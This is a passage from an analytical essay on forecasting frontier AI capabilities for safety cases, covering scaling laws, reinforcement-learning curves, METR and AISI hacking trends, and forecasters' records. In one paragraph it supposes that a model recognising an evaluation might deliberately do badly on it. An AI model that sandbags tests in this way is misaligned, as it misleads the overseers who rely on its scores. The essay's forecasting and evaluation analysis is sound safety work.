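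The most promising successor is *Hinted Scaling Laws*, from November 2026, which uses hints instead of fine-tuning. The researchers show the model the beginning of a worked solution, show it a solution with some of the words hidden, or let a second model that has seen the solution influence each token. They tested the last method on Delphi, a series of models that differ in size but share a training recipe. Using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP to within three points of the true score, 25.9%. An ordinary fit to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with a hundred times more compute reduced that error by only a point.

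This extrapolation ratio of 1,000 is a big advance on Snell and colleagues' factor of four. Over several families of models on GSM8K, competition mathematics and a very hard set of exam questions, the method also had a median error of 4.3 points, against 21 for ordinary fits. But its accuracy depends on the kind of hint and the number of training runs at each scale. On Delphi, one of the two simpler kinds of hint gave forecasts that were much too low beyond a tenfold jump, and the other gave forecasts that were much too high. With one training run at each scale instead of several, the average error of the best method rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. A reviewer would want the developer to choose the kind of hint and the number of repeats before seeing any results.

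Giving hints requires a known solution to each task. That is feasible for attacks on flaws that security researchers have already documented, and the paper suggests that a model could start partway through a recording of a successful attempt. The paper doesn't try this for agents or safety tests. A kind of attack nobody has invented yet would have no solution to draw hints from.

### Abilities that were there all along

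The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the addition of large numbers as an example of emergence. Models improved sharply at this task when people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. A curve of score against compute would not have predicted the improvement, because it came from a change in how people used the models.

Wei and colleagues list addition of four- and five-digit numbers as emerging in GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP when the model has to answer directly. Another group fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out their intermediate steps, and this began to help with eight-digit addition at 8.9 × 10^19 FLOP, about 3,500 times less compute. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ and the fine-tuning may have taught the LaMDA models something new about addition. Still, a developer that had tested only direct answers would have greatly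 overestimated the scale at which a model could be useful for arithmetic.

Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings forward a real change in the model or reveals an ability that was already there. The answer doesn't matter much for an inability argument, which has to hold even if users fine-tune the model. An ability that a few hundred examples can produce should count as one the model has. The developer should therefore forecast the score after fine-tuning, which starts to rise earlier than the score from prompting alone. Snell and colleagues' method forecasts when the prompting score starts to rise, so a developer who used it unchanged in a safety case could conclude that a model lacks an ability that an attacker could produce with one cheap training run.

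Testing existing models with every known technique makes a late discovery less likely, but it doesn't cover techniques that people invent after the approval. Stronger models may also become harder to test. In his November essay for OpenAI, Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it, and the developer would then extrapolate from scores that are too low.

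### Abilities nobody was testing for

Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that developers don't explicitly train for most of the tasks a model can do from a few examples, so nobody is likely to know the full list. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says of far stronger models that it was "not at all clear a priori" that their recent abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics would appear at the losses where they did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted by thezvi, says more bluntly that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear where. His claim is hard to verify because companies keep most of their internal forecasts private, but Pachocki's account gives no reason to think OpenAI was an exception.

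The jump in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 is a slightly different case, because OpenAI was already testing for it with open problems. The solutions then arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. A model that gets most of the way to a proof hasn't solved the problem, so the models may have been getting steadily closer without the results showing it. Alternatively, their ability may really have jumped. OpenAI could find out by grading how far each of the earlier models' failed attempts got. If the quality had been rising all along, a finer measure might have given some warning.

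No such check is possible for the unknown abilities Pachocki expects at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, and he warns that "we may not be testing for them today". That warning would make it harder for the developer to argue later that a model at that loss lacks dangerous abilities. The developer could forecast the model's hacking and biology scores perfectly and still miss a dangerous ability in some other area. A reviewer could then approve a dangerous model even though the safety case's premise about the forecast was true.

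The developer can reduce this risk by asking people outside the company to propose harms and tasks, and by including broad tests of abilities like planning or deception, which might matter for many kinds of harm. It can also limit its claim to named domains. But the model will also have abilities outside those domains, so the rest of the safety case would have to rely on safeguards that don't depend on knowing what the model can do.

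Pachocki replies that loss is useful because it can indicate when to expect surprises, even if it can't indicate what they will be. Since he thinks abilities come mainly from pretraining, he expects further progress there to bring more surprises. This claim is weaker than a capability forecast but more believable. Developers can often predict loss quite well, and a reviewer could use the prediction without knowing which abilities would come with it. If the forecast loss were lower than any thoroughly tested model's, the reviewer could refuse to accept inability as the main argument for the run.

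An unusually low loss is a good reason to expect new abilities, but they can also appear at a loss that earlier models had already reached. OpenAI's models kept improving during the flat stretch after GPT-4, and thezvi attributes nearly all of that progress to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

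## Reinforcement learning, tools and new algorithms

OpenAI's flat stretch is the clearest example of how a pretraining forecast can miss some of what makes a model more capable. A developer that had perfectly predicted the company's pretraining losses from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would have expected very little progress over almost three years.

### Little change in loss, a large change in capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index. The best reasoning models rose from 136.6 (o1-mini, September 2024) to 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro, October 2025) on this index, or nearly 13 points a year, while non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. Some jumps were sudden. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while GPT-5.1, released four weeks earlier, scored 17.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI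 benchmark game*.

The claim that the loss stayed flat is less secure. It rests on thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart, because the text of OpenAI's essay gives losses only for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a later model at about 0.76. The tokenizer also changed after GPT-4, which could hide real progress. If the newer tokenizer split OpenAI's code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 1.01 instead of 0.91. A flat loss would then hide a bigger improvement than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

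Pretraining compute offers a check that doesn't depend on tokenizers. Earlier GPT models each used roughly a hundred times more than the one before, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment, and Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. A marginal claim based on pretraining compute would therefore have failed for GPT-5, which was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite using less. Better pretraining methods may explain part of this, but a forecast based on compute would have missed those too.

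### Forecasting the reinforcement-learning stage

The developer therefore has to forecast reinforcement learning as well. The main public attempt comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves as training goes on:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far, and R0 is the share the model solved at the start. A is the share it would approach with unlimited compute, Cmid is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises.

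The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems that a program could check. In the largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the extended curve closely matched the results up to 100,000. For Scout, a larger Llama 4 model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. They measured the scores on 1,000 problems held back from the training set. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another. A single run on mathematics and programming together also followed its curves.

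This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can be predictable, but it doesn't show that a developer could forecast a run before it starts. Each forecast used the first part of the run it was predicting, and the formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. Scout had a much higher ceiling than the smaller model and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, so the smaller model's curve would have given a far too low forecast for Scout. Khatri and colleagues leave a formula that also covers model size and pretraining compute to future work. Two groups have since begun to develop such a formula, but only one tested its extrapolations, and only on problems similar to those used in training.

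The forecasts also covered only a two- to threefold increase in compute. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI's reinforcement-learning compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports reliable extrapolation over two orders of magnitude, but it measures agents by Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, because their average scores per episode didn't improve smoothly. An Elo rating is relative, so a developer would still have to work out which rating corresponds to being able to break into a network.

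### Two curves that fit equally well

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a simpler formula, a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Meta has reported gains of this kind in the training scores of its Muse Spark model. The two formulas are hard to tell apart over a short range. Suppose a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60% and is now halfway between them, with B = 1. Extending the S-curve, and a straight line with the same slope at that point, gives these forecasts:

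| Compute, relative to now | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 45% | 45% |
| 2× | 50% | 50% |
| 10× | 57% | 62% |
| 100× | 60% | 80% |

Both formulas would pass a back-test that only doubled the compute, although their forecasts differ by 20 points at a hundred times the compute. The straight line is sometimes the less cautious choice, because the S-curve is still getting steeper early in training. If the developer drew its line at a tenth of the midpoint's compute, the line would predict 38% for the midpoint, where the S-curve gives 45%. A developer making an inability argument should report the higher forecast until it has a reason to prefer one formula.

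Cheng and colleagues fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of training on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. When the model was trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, its later scores stayed closer to the straight line. When they added 5,000 programming problems, its progress levelled off and the S-curve predicted the later scores better. Nobody could have known from the first 200 steps which formula to choose, and adding about a tenth more data was enough to change which one predicted better.

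They also derive both formulas from a simplified model of training, in which reinforcement learning makes a language model choose workable strategies more often. The derivation gives some reason to expect smooth curves, but it covers only a limited stretch of training, so it can't justify a forecast for ten times the compute.

### From one set of tasks to another

Developers usually train on problems that a program can grade, while the reviewer cares about hacking or biology. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a curve for the training tasks is a poor guide to performance in a different domain. Their forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for programming and planning. Training on the same mathematics problems also shifted the performance of Qwen and Google's Gemma 3 in opposite directions on many other tasks, so a developer couldn't have predicted one model's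 changes from the other's.

Khatri and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. With small batches (few problems per update), scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving while scores on problems held back from the training set continued to rise. The two kinds of score were correlated overall, but the researchers deliberately fitted their curves to scores on problems like those in training and left open the question of generalization. That is a sensible way to compare recipes, but for a safety case the developer needs the curve for the proxy tasks, even though it will probably be noisier.

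The measured effect of training also depends on how many attempts the model gets. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base models rarely solved, mathematics training raised Qwen's single-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Gemma's single-attempt rate fell, but it also solved more problems when given 1,024 attempts. A reviewer who saw only Gemma's single-attempt score would have concluded that training had made it worse at the task.

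This can happen because the score over many attempts depends mostly on problems the model almost never solves. If training raises the success rate on such a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the average single-attempt score hardly changes, but the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to 64%. Training can also lower that chance by making the model abandon a rare strategy that some problems need. Cheng and colleagues most often found that single-attempt scores improved while the model solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. The developer therefore has to forecast single-attempt and many-attempt scores separately for each domain.

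### Thinking time, tools and fine-tuning

A trained model can perform better without further training if its users let it think for longer. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurately extrapolating a model's error rate on a mathematics test as it wrote longer chains of thought. If such results also hold for dangerous tasks, a developer could at least include thinking time in its forecast. The forecast should then assume the most thinking time that an attacker could plausibly give the model, because a model tested with short answers will look weaker than the same model given hours to think.

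Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules based on pretraining scale would miss gains from reasoning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and Caputo thought regulators might have to stretch the wording about training compute quite far to cover what makes reasoning models capable. Part of the essay is out of date, because Caputo wrote it in January 2025, when pretraining seemed to be reaching its limits, and OpenAI's pretraining losses have fallen steeply since. Transformer's explanation of the slowdown, that companies had run short of chips and found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, now looks more plausible. This makes forecasting harder, since the next model may gain from pretraining and reasoning at once.

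*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) proposed a common unit for improvements made after training. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply its training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the tools, prompting methods, scaffolding and similar techniques they examined were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

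The Apple team's formula for benchmark scores can convert such factors into changes in score. In the earlier example, a model scored 40% with 10^21 FLOP and 60% with 10^22. Multiplying the second model's compute by five would raise its score to 71%, and multiplying it by 20 would raise it to 79%. If a developer forecast 60% and its threshold was 70%, a single new tool worth a factor of five would let users take the model past the threshold.

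Davidson and colleagues' numbers come from older models, so they shouldn't go straight into a safety case today. Asking a model to work step by step probably adds much less when reinforcement learning has already trained it to do so. But a model that can use a debugger or run for days may gain more from good tools than any model could in 2023. The compute-equivalent gain is still a useful unit, but its size also differs between tasks, so the developer has to measure it on its own proxy tasks for each new generation of models.

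Extra compute cannot substitute for some improvements. Khatri and colleagues found that doing the calculations in a model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling on its score from 0.52 to 0.61. If those estimates are right, more reinforcement learning under the old settings would never have got the model to 0.61. A developer that converted every expected improvement into extra compute on its old curve could therefore never forecast a score above the old ceiling.

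### Better algorithms while the forecast ages

Effective compute applies a similar conversion to training methods and data. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, a run that uses it counts as three times as large. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress is worth about 6x a year, but the range runs from 1x (no progress) to 50x, so giving only the central figure leaves out most of the uncertainty.

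Suppose a developer makes its forecast nine months before the run ends and keeps adopting better methods in the meantime. The growth in effective compute is the annual rate raised to the power of 0.75. The last column shows what would happen to a forecast of 60% under the same benchmark formula:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth over nine months | Score, if the forecast was 60% |
|---|---|---|
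| 1x | 1.0x | 60% |
| 3x | 2.3x | 66% |
| 6x | 3.8x | 70% |
| 50x | 18.8x | 78% |

Even the 3x rate adds six points, more than the average error in the Apple team's back-tests. At 6x, the developer would reach a threshold of 70% without increasing its computing budget. The 6x rate would also lower the loss of a run with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens from 1.94 to about 1.90 under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. That change is small, but it is about as large as the gap between the two fits at that size.

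Whether to add this growth to the forecast depends on which runs the forecast is based on. A developer that extrapolates from last year's models has to add the year of progress since then. If it has just done its small-scale runs with the planned recipe, the forecast already includes that recipe's improvements, and the table doesn't apply as long as the recipe stays the same. A trend across many developers' models usually includes some average rate of progress, so adding another 6x would count the same progress twice.

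The average may also be a poor guide to the next nine months, now that AI helps to design OpenAI's models. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher quoted by thezvi, describes a possible loop in which clever ideas lower the loss and the improved models are better at coming up with clever ideas. Pachocki expects a burst of pretraining advances, partly because researchers in the field have often missed simple insights for years. He grants that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Experiments take time and chips however good the ideas are, which is a reason to expect slower progress than in the recent run of proofs.

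A developer that uses a capable model to work on its training code may find, partway through a run, an improvement that its staff would have taken a year to find. A forecast based on the annual progress of human researchers would not account for this.

### Holding the recipe still

The best fix is to make the forecast cover the same training and setup as the run. Before the run, the developer would write down the architecture, the data, the reinforcement-learning method and tasks, the thinking budget and the tools it plans to provide. It would then forecast the final model's score on the proxy tasks under this plan.

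To forecast capabilities after reinforcement learning, the developer has to train its small models with reinforcement learning too, and measure how their performance ceiling changes with the size of the base model. It can back-test the procedure by using old small models to predict how its last large model performed after post-training. This costs more than a pretraining forecast, and very small models may learn almost nothing from reinforcement learning. In that case, the developer has no curve to extend and shouldn't substitute the pretraining curve. The developer also has to leave a margin for unplanned improvements that users will find.

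The approval should lapse if the developer makes a material change. Whether a change is material can depend on the rest of the recipe and on the model, so a reviewer can't keep a permanent list of harmless changes. In Khatri and colleagues' first experiments, the choice of loss function, the batch size and the numerical precision all affected the ceiling, while several other choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached it. When they reversed one choice at a time in their final recipe, hardly any moved the ceiling much. The precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model under that recipe but helped again on Scout. A change that affects only speed also matters if the run will stop before it reaches the ceiling. In the example with a start of 30% and a ceiling of 60%, a model that would have reached 45% would reach 50% with a method that was twice as efficient.

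A training recipe may have to change over nine months because the run becomes unstable, engineers find bugs, or a change would make the model safer. The developer can prepare for much of this by listing the repairs it might need, such as going back to an earlier checkpoint with the same settings, and testing them in its small runs. If it needs to make an unplanned change, it should stop the run until it has repeated the relevant small runs and the reviewer has accepted a new forecast. Most engineers would consider fixing the numerical precision of one layer routine maintenance, but under some recipes that would be enough to take the model past a threshold it was previously forecast not to reach.

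## Forecasting whether a dangerous capability threshold will be crossed

If a developer keeps the training recipe fixed, it can forecast a model's score on its proxy tasks. But a safety case depends on whether the model will cross a capability threshold, and forecasting that from general capability relies on two assumptions. The first is that a more capable model does correspondingly better on the proxy tasks, and the second is that a model that does better on those tasks is correspondingly more dangerous. Either relationship can be weaker than the developer assumes, so the developer can forecast general capability accurately and still be wrong about whether the model will cross the threshold.

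### Long tasks and small models

Small-scale runs are least informative about long agentic tasks, in which a model has to plan, use tools and recover from its mistakes over many hours. Small models score zero on these tasks, and a row of zeros has no slope to extend. The time horizon, a measure that METR (2026) updated in January, partly gets around this by mixing long tasks with short ones. METR times or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has the models attempt the tasks, and fits a curve of this form to each model's results:

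success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the horizon (the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time), and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model that can do only one-minute tasks still gets a horizon, so METR can put it on the same chart as one that can do five-hour tasks.

Even with this curve, small models don't provide good evidence about long tasks. With β = 1, a model with a one-minute horizon would complete a 12-hour task about once in 720 attempts. A developer that saw no successes in a hundred attempts couldn't tell whether the true rate was one in 720 or one in a million, and those rates would lead to very different forecasts for a larger model. Very small models may also be unable to use the tools at all, in which case their failures reveal little about their hacking skill.

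A model whose horizon is shorter than an attack may still be able to carry it out. With the same β, a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds on 9% of 50-hour tasks, so an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts would have an 85% chance of at least one success.

### Which years to fit

Because small runs are so uninformative here, forecasters usually extend a trend across released models instead. METR's horizons have grown roughly exponentially with release date, but the rate depends heavily on which models go into the fit. This table starts from METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was 320 minutes, and applies the three doubling times that METR gives:

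| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon one year later | Time to reach 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6x | 19 hours | 19 months |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9x | 37 hours | 12 months |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17x | 93 hours | 8 months |

A developer whose run would finish ten months after Opus 4.5's release could claim to stay under a 40-hour threshold based on two of these fits, but not the third. The starting point is also uncertain, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The forecast for a year after release ranges from 10 hours, using the lower end and the slowest growth, to 211 hours, using the upper end and the fastest growth.

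The long window has more data, but many of its models predate today's training methods, while the short one reflects those methods but contains few models. METR had suspected a faster pace in its original 2025 report, but according to the post *METR Time Horizons*, it had only six data points to go on. The post forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of compute spending. That may be right, but a developer making an inability argument shouldn't count on a slowdown before it shows up in the data.

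The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks. METR had measured how long humans take for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest, so it has the least data on the task lengths that matter most for a dangerous model.

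### Forecasting scores by date

Epoch AI's combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, has been much steadier. According to Epoch AI, its frontier has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. In a rough back-test using the published table, a straight line fitted to the nine record-setting reasoning models up to December 2025 predicts a score of 160.7 for Claude Fable 5, which was released in June 2026 and scored 162.5.

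The same line was almost exactly right for GPT-5.3 Codex in February, 1.3 points too low for GPT-5.4 Pro in March and 2.7 points too low for GPT-5.5 Pro in April. The largest miss is about two and a half months of progress. This is a good record, but Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as it adds results, so a forecaster in December 2025 would have had slightly different numbers. The sizeable errors were also all underestimates, which are the dangerous kind of error for an inability argument.

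In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark scores from release dates in two steps. They fitted a straight line from release date to a measure of general ability, then an S-shaped curve from that measure to the benchmark score. The measure was either the main component of a model's scores on other benchmarks, much like the one Ruan and colleagues used, or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They also tried starting from training compute instead of release date, and predicting the benchmark score directly, without the measure of general ability.

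They back-tested all six combinations on 38 models. After dividing the models by release date into four groups, they fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the frontier models in the next one. These are the typical errors (root mean square, in percentage points):

| Middle step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
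| Main component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better forecasts than compute whenever the forecast used an intermediate step. Pimpale and colleagues suspect this is because release date captures improvements in algorithms as well as growth in compute.

They then used the Elo-based method to forecast how agents would score in January 2026. They predicted that agents with a simple scaffold would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and 55% on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag hacking challenges. For agents with the best scaffolds available, they predicted 87% and 66%. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold changes the forecast by 33 points, more than three times the method's typical error.

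The method's error on agent tasks is probably larger than 9.5 points. The back-test used six benchmarks of questions and instructions and no agent tasks, and some of its test periods were only two months long, whereas the forecasts for January 2026 were made almost a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues also fitted mostly models from before the shift to reasoning and warned that progress might be faster than they predicted. Their 95% interval for when agents would reach 90% on Cybench ran from April 2026 to April 2029. For matching experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, it ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Either interval is long enough for several generations of model, so a reviewer could not use it to determine whether the next run would be the one to reach that level.

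### Hacking broke its trend twice

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks models' hacking ability with a series like METR's. It uses the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, and caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8x a year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or growth of 5.9x a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

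Only a rough estimate of the miss is possible. AISI puts the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. If that model was on the trend, doubling every 4.7 months would give about 45 minutes by April 2026. But Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that AISI estimates at more than eight hours.

AISI refitted the February trend with each model left out in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This showed that the fit depended little on any one model, but not that later models would stay on the line. A developer could still easily have presented the check in a safety case as evidence that the forecast was reliable. Testing whether the trend continues requires a back-test on later models, which this trend failed within three months. AISI warns that its curve isn't a prediction and that its evidence doesn't show when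 AI will reach any particular threshold.

OpenAI's ratings moved just as fast, from High to Critical in seven months. In February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in hacking as a precaution, and in September it announced that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. These ratings are judgments, and a precautionary High doesn't establish exactly where GPT-5.3-Codex stood, so they aren't a sound basis for computing a rate. They still indicate that a reviewer might have little time between the first warning and the threshold.

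The change is even sharper on AISI's hardest test, Zero Energy. AISI hardened this simulated company network with outside help and did not plant a route for an attacker to find. The model starts with a network connection but no login details and must take control of the research division's Windows systems. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt and that both Astra models had succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A developer that had tested Sol on this range and nothing easier would have had only failures to cite in its safety case for the next model.

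### Why the index stayed steady

Anyone watching only the Epoch index would have noticed little of this. The index rose by about ten points between GPT-5.3 Codex in February and Astra in September, compared with the eight expected from the trend of 14 points a year. Lee's Epoch AI note, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives index scores of 166 for Astra and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap is three or four months of ordinary progress, yet Astra always solved Zero Energy and Sol never did.

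Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose an index is the plain average of 36 benchmarks, 3 of which test hacking. If the scores on those three each jump by 24 points, the index rises by only two. Surprises in other domains will often offset one another if they are reasonably independent. The index can therefore be steady even when scores in a single domain are not.

Developers also choose which capabilities to focus on. A company that shifts reinforcement learning from other areas to finding software flaws can speed up progress in hacking without changing the overall score much. In Lee's breakdown by domain, Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167 despite being two points behind overall. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was similarly uneven. It was the first model OpenAI released at its High threshold for AI self-improvement,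 but its results on high-level biology tests fell slightly, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Part of the contrast comes from the units. When progress is steady, a time horizon grows exponentially and the index grows linearly. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before checking them for acceleration, so that both measures lie on roughly linear scales. But a reviewer has to consider the horizons themselves, because a model that can work unaided for two days is much more dangerous than one that can work for two hours.

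Even the total may be less steady than it looks, because Epoch AI can only score models it has access to. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on the index Anthropic uses had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of its estimated acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considers that figure very uncertain. It also cautioned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that nothing had changed apart from a single step at Mythos, but the results from internal models rule that out.

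Outsiders can't check this fully, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. But a developer preparing a safety case has its own unreleased results, and a reviewer should insist that the developer include them in the fit. A trend fitted only to public models could be several months out of date at a company whose progress has just sped up.

### From the range to a real network

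Passing the proxy tasks doesn't settle how dangerous a model is. For Zero Energy, AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no people responding to the attack. AISI also disabled one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

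Other differences make the real danger greater than the test suggests. The same official notes that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. AISI believes that bigger budgets, better scaffolding or a human guiding the model could all improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Differences in opposite directions don't cancel out in an inability argument, because the developer has to show that an attacker will fail against realistic targets, including badly defended ones.

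There is decent evidence that benchmark trends exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) had six models attempt real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of the research tasks AI can do in practice. His main evidence is that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

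METR found a similar gap when it added tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A program can't easily grade such work, so reinforcement learning is harder to apply to it.

How much this can reassure a developer depends on the domain. In hacking, a model can find out within seconds whether an exploit works, so hacking more closely resembles the tasks on which models have improved fastest. An attacker also doesn't need work of the quality expected from an employee. Making a biological weapon involves slow laboratory work and results that are hard to interpret, so the gap between tests and practice could be wider there. A developer could reasonably discount a high biology score for this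 reason, but it would need experiments with people in laboratories to justify the size of the discount, because Naam's evidence comes from office work at AI companies.

### The record of human forecasters

A developer could ask experts to weigh all this instead of extending a curve. The Forecasting Research Institute has compared some predictions from its 2022 forecasting tournament with what happened. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard benchmarks.

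The institute's 2025 study of biological risk is closer to what a safety case needs. Experts in the study forecast when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most didn't expect this before 2030, but testing soon afterwards showed that OpenAI's o3 already matched such a team. A panel asked to forecast the next model's abilities can therefore be wrong about what existing models can do.

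People with much better access have also been surprised. Britain's AI minister said that models were not originally expected to pass Zero Energy until next year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*. thezvi writes that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasters can also be too optimistic, as Naam complains, but he is mainly criticizing forecasts of useful work in companies. The well-known errors in forecasting whether a model will pass a well-defined test by a certain date have mostly been underestimates.

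A few prominent questions are too small a sample for a reliable correction factor, and people tend to remember the surprises. Still, they give a reviewer little reason to trust a panel's reassuring forecast over a worrying trend. A panel is more useful for suggesting what might change the trend, such as a new training method its members have seen working.

### Trends belong to the industry

Every trend by date describes the best models released at the time and doesn't account for the planned run's compute, data or method. If two developers plan runs that will finish on the same day, one with a hundred times the compute of the other, the trend gives both the same forecast. That forecast will be too high for a company well behind the frontier and may be too low for one with a new method.

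Release dates also come later than the dates on which training ends. If a developer releases a model four months after training ends, a trend of 14 points a year fitted to release dates will put that model nearly five points too low on the day training ends. Approval before training is partly about what happens inside the company, so the developer should fit the trend to the dates on which training ends.

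If frontier training were halted and each run needed approval, the trend would lose much of its basis, because it comes from a period when many companies were constantly starting larger runs. Extending it through a year without frontier training would probably give too high a forecast, but research on algorithms could continue, so assuming no progress would understate the risk. The trend would still be useful as a check. If a leading developer forecasts that a model will fall well below the industry's trend for that date, a reviewer can ask why, and a much smaller computing budget would be a good answer.

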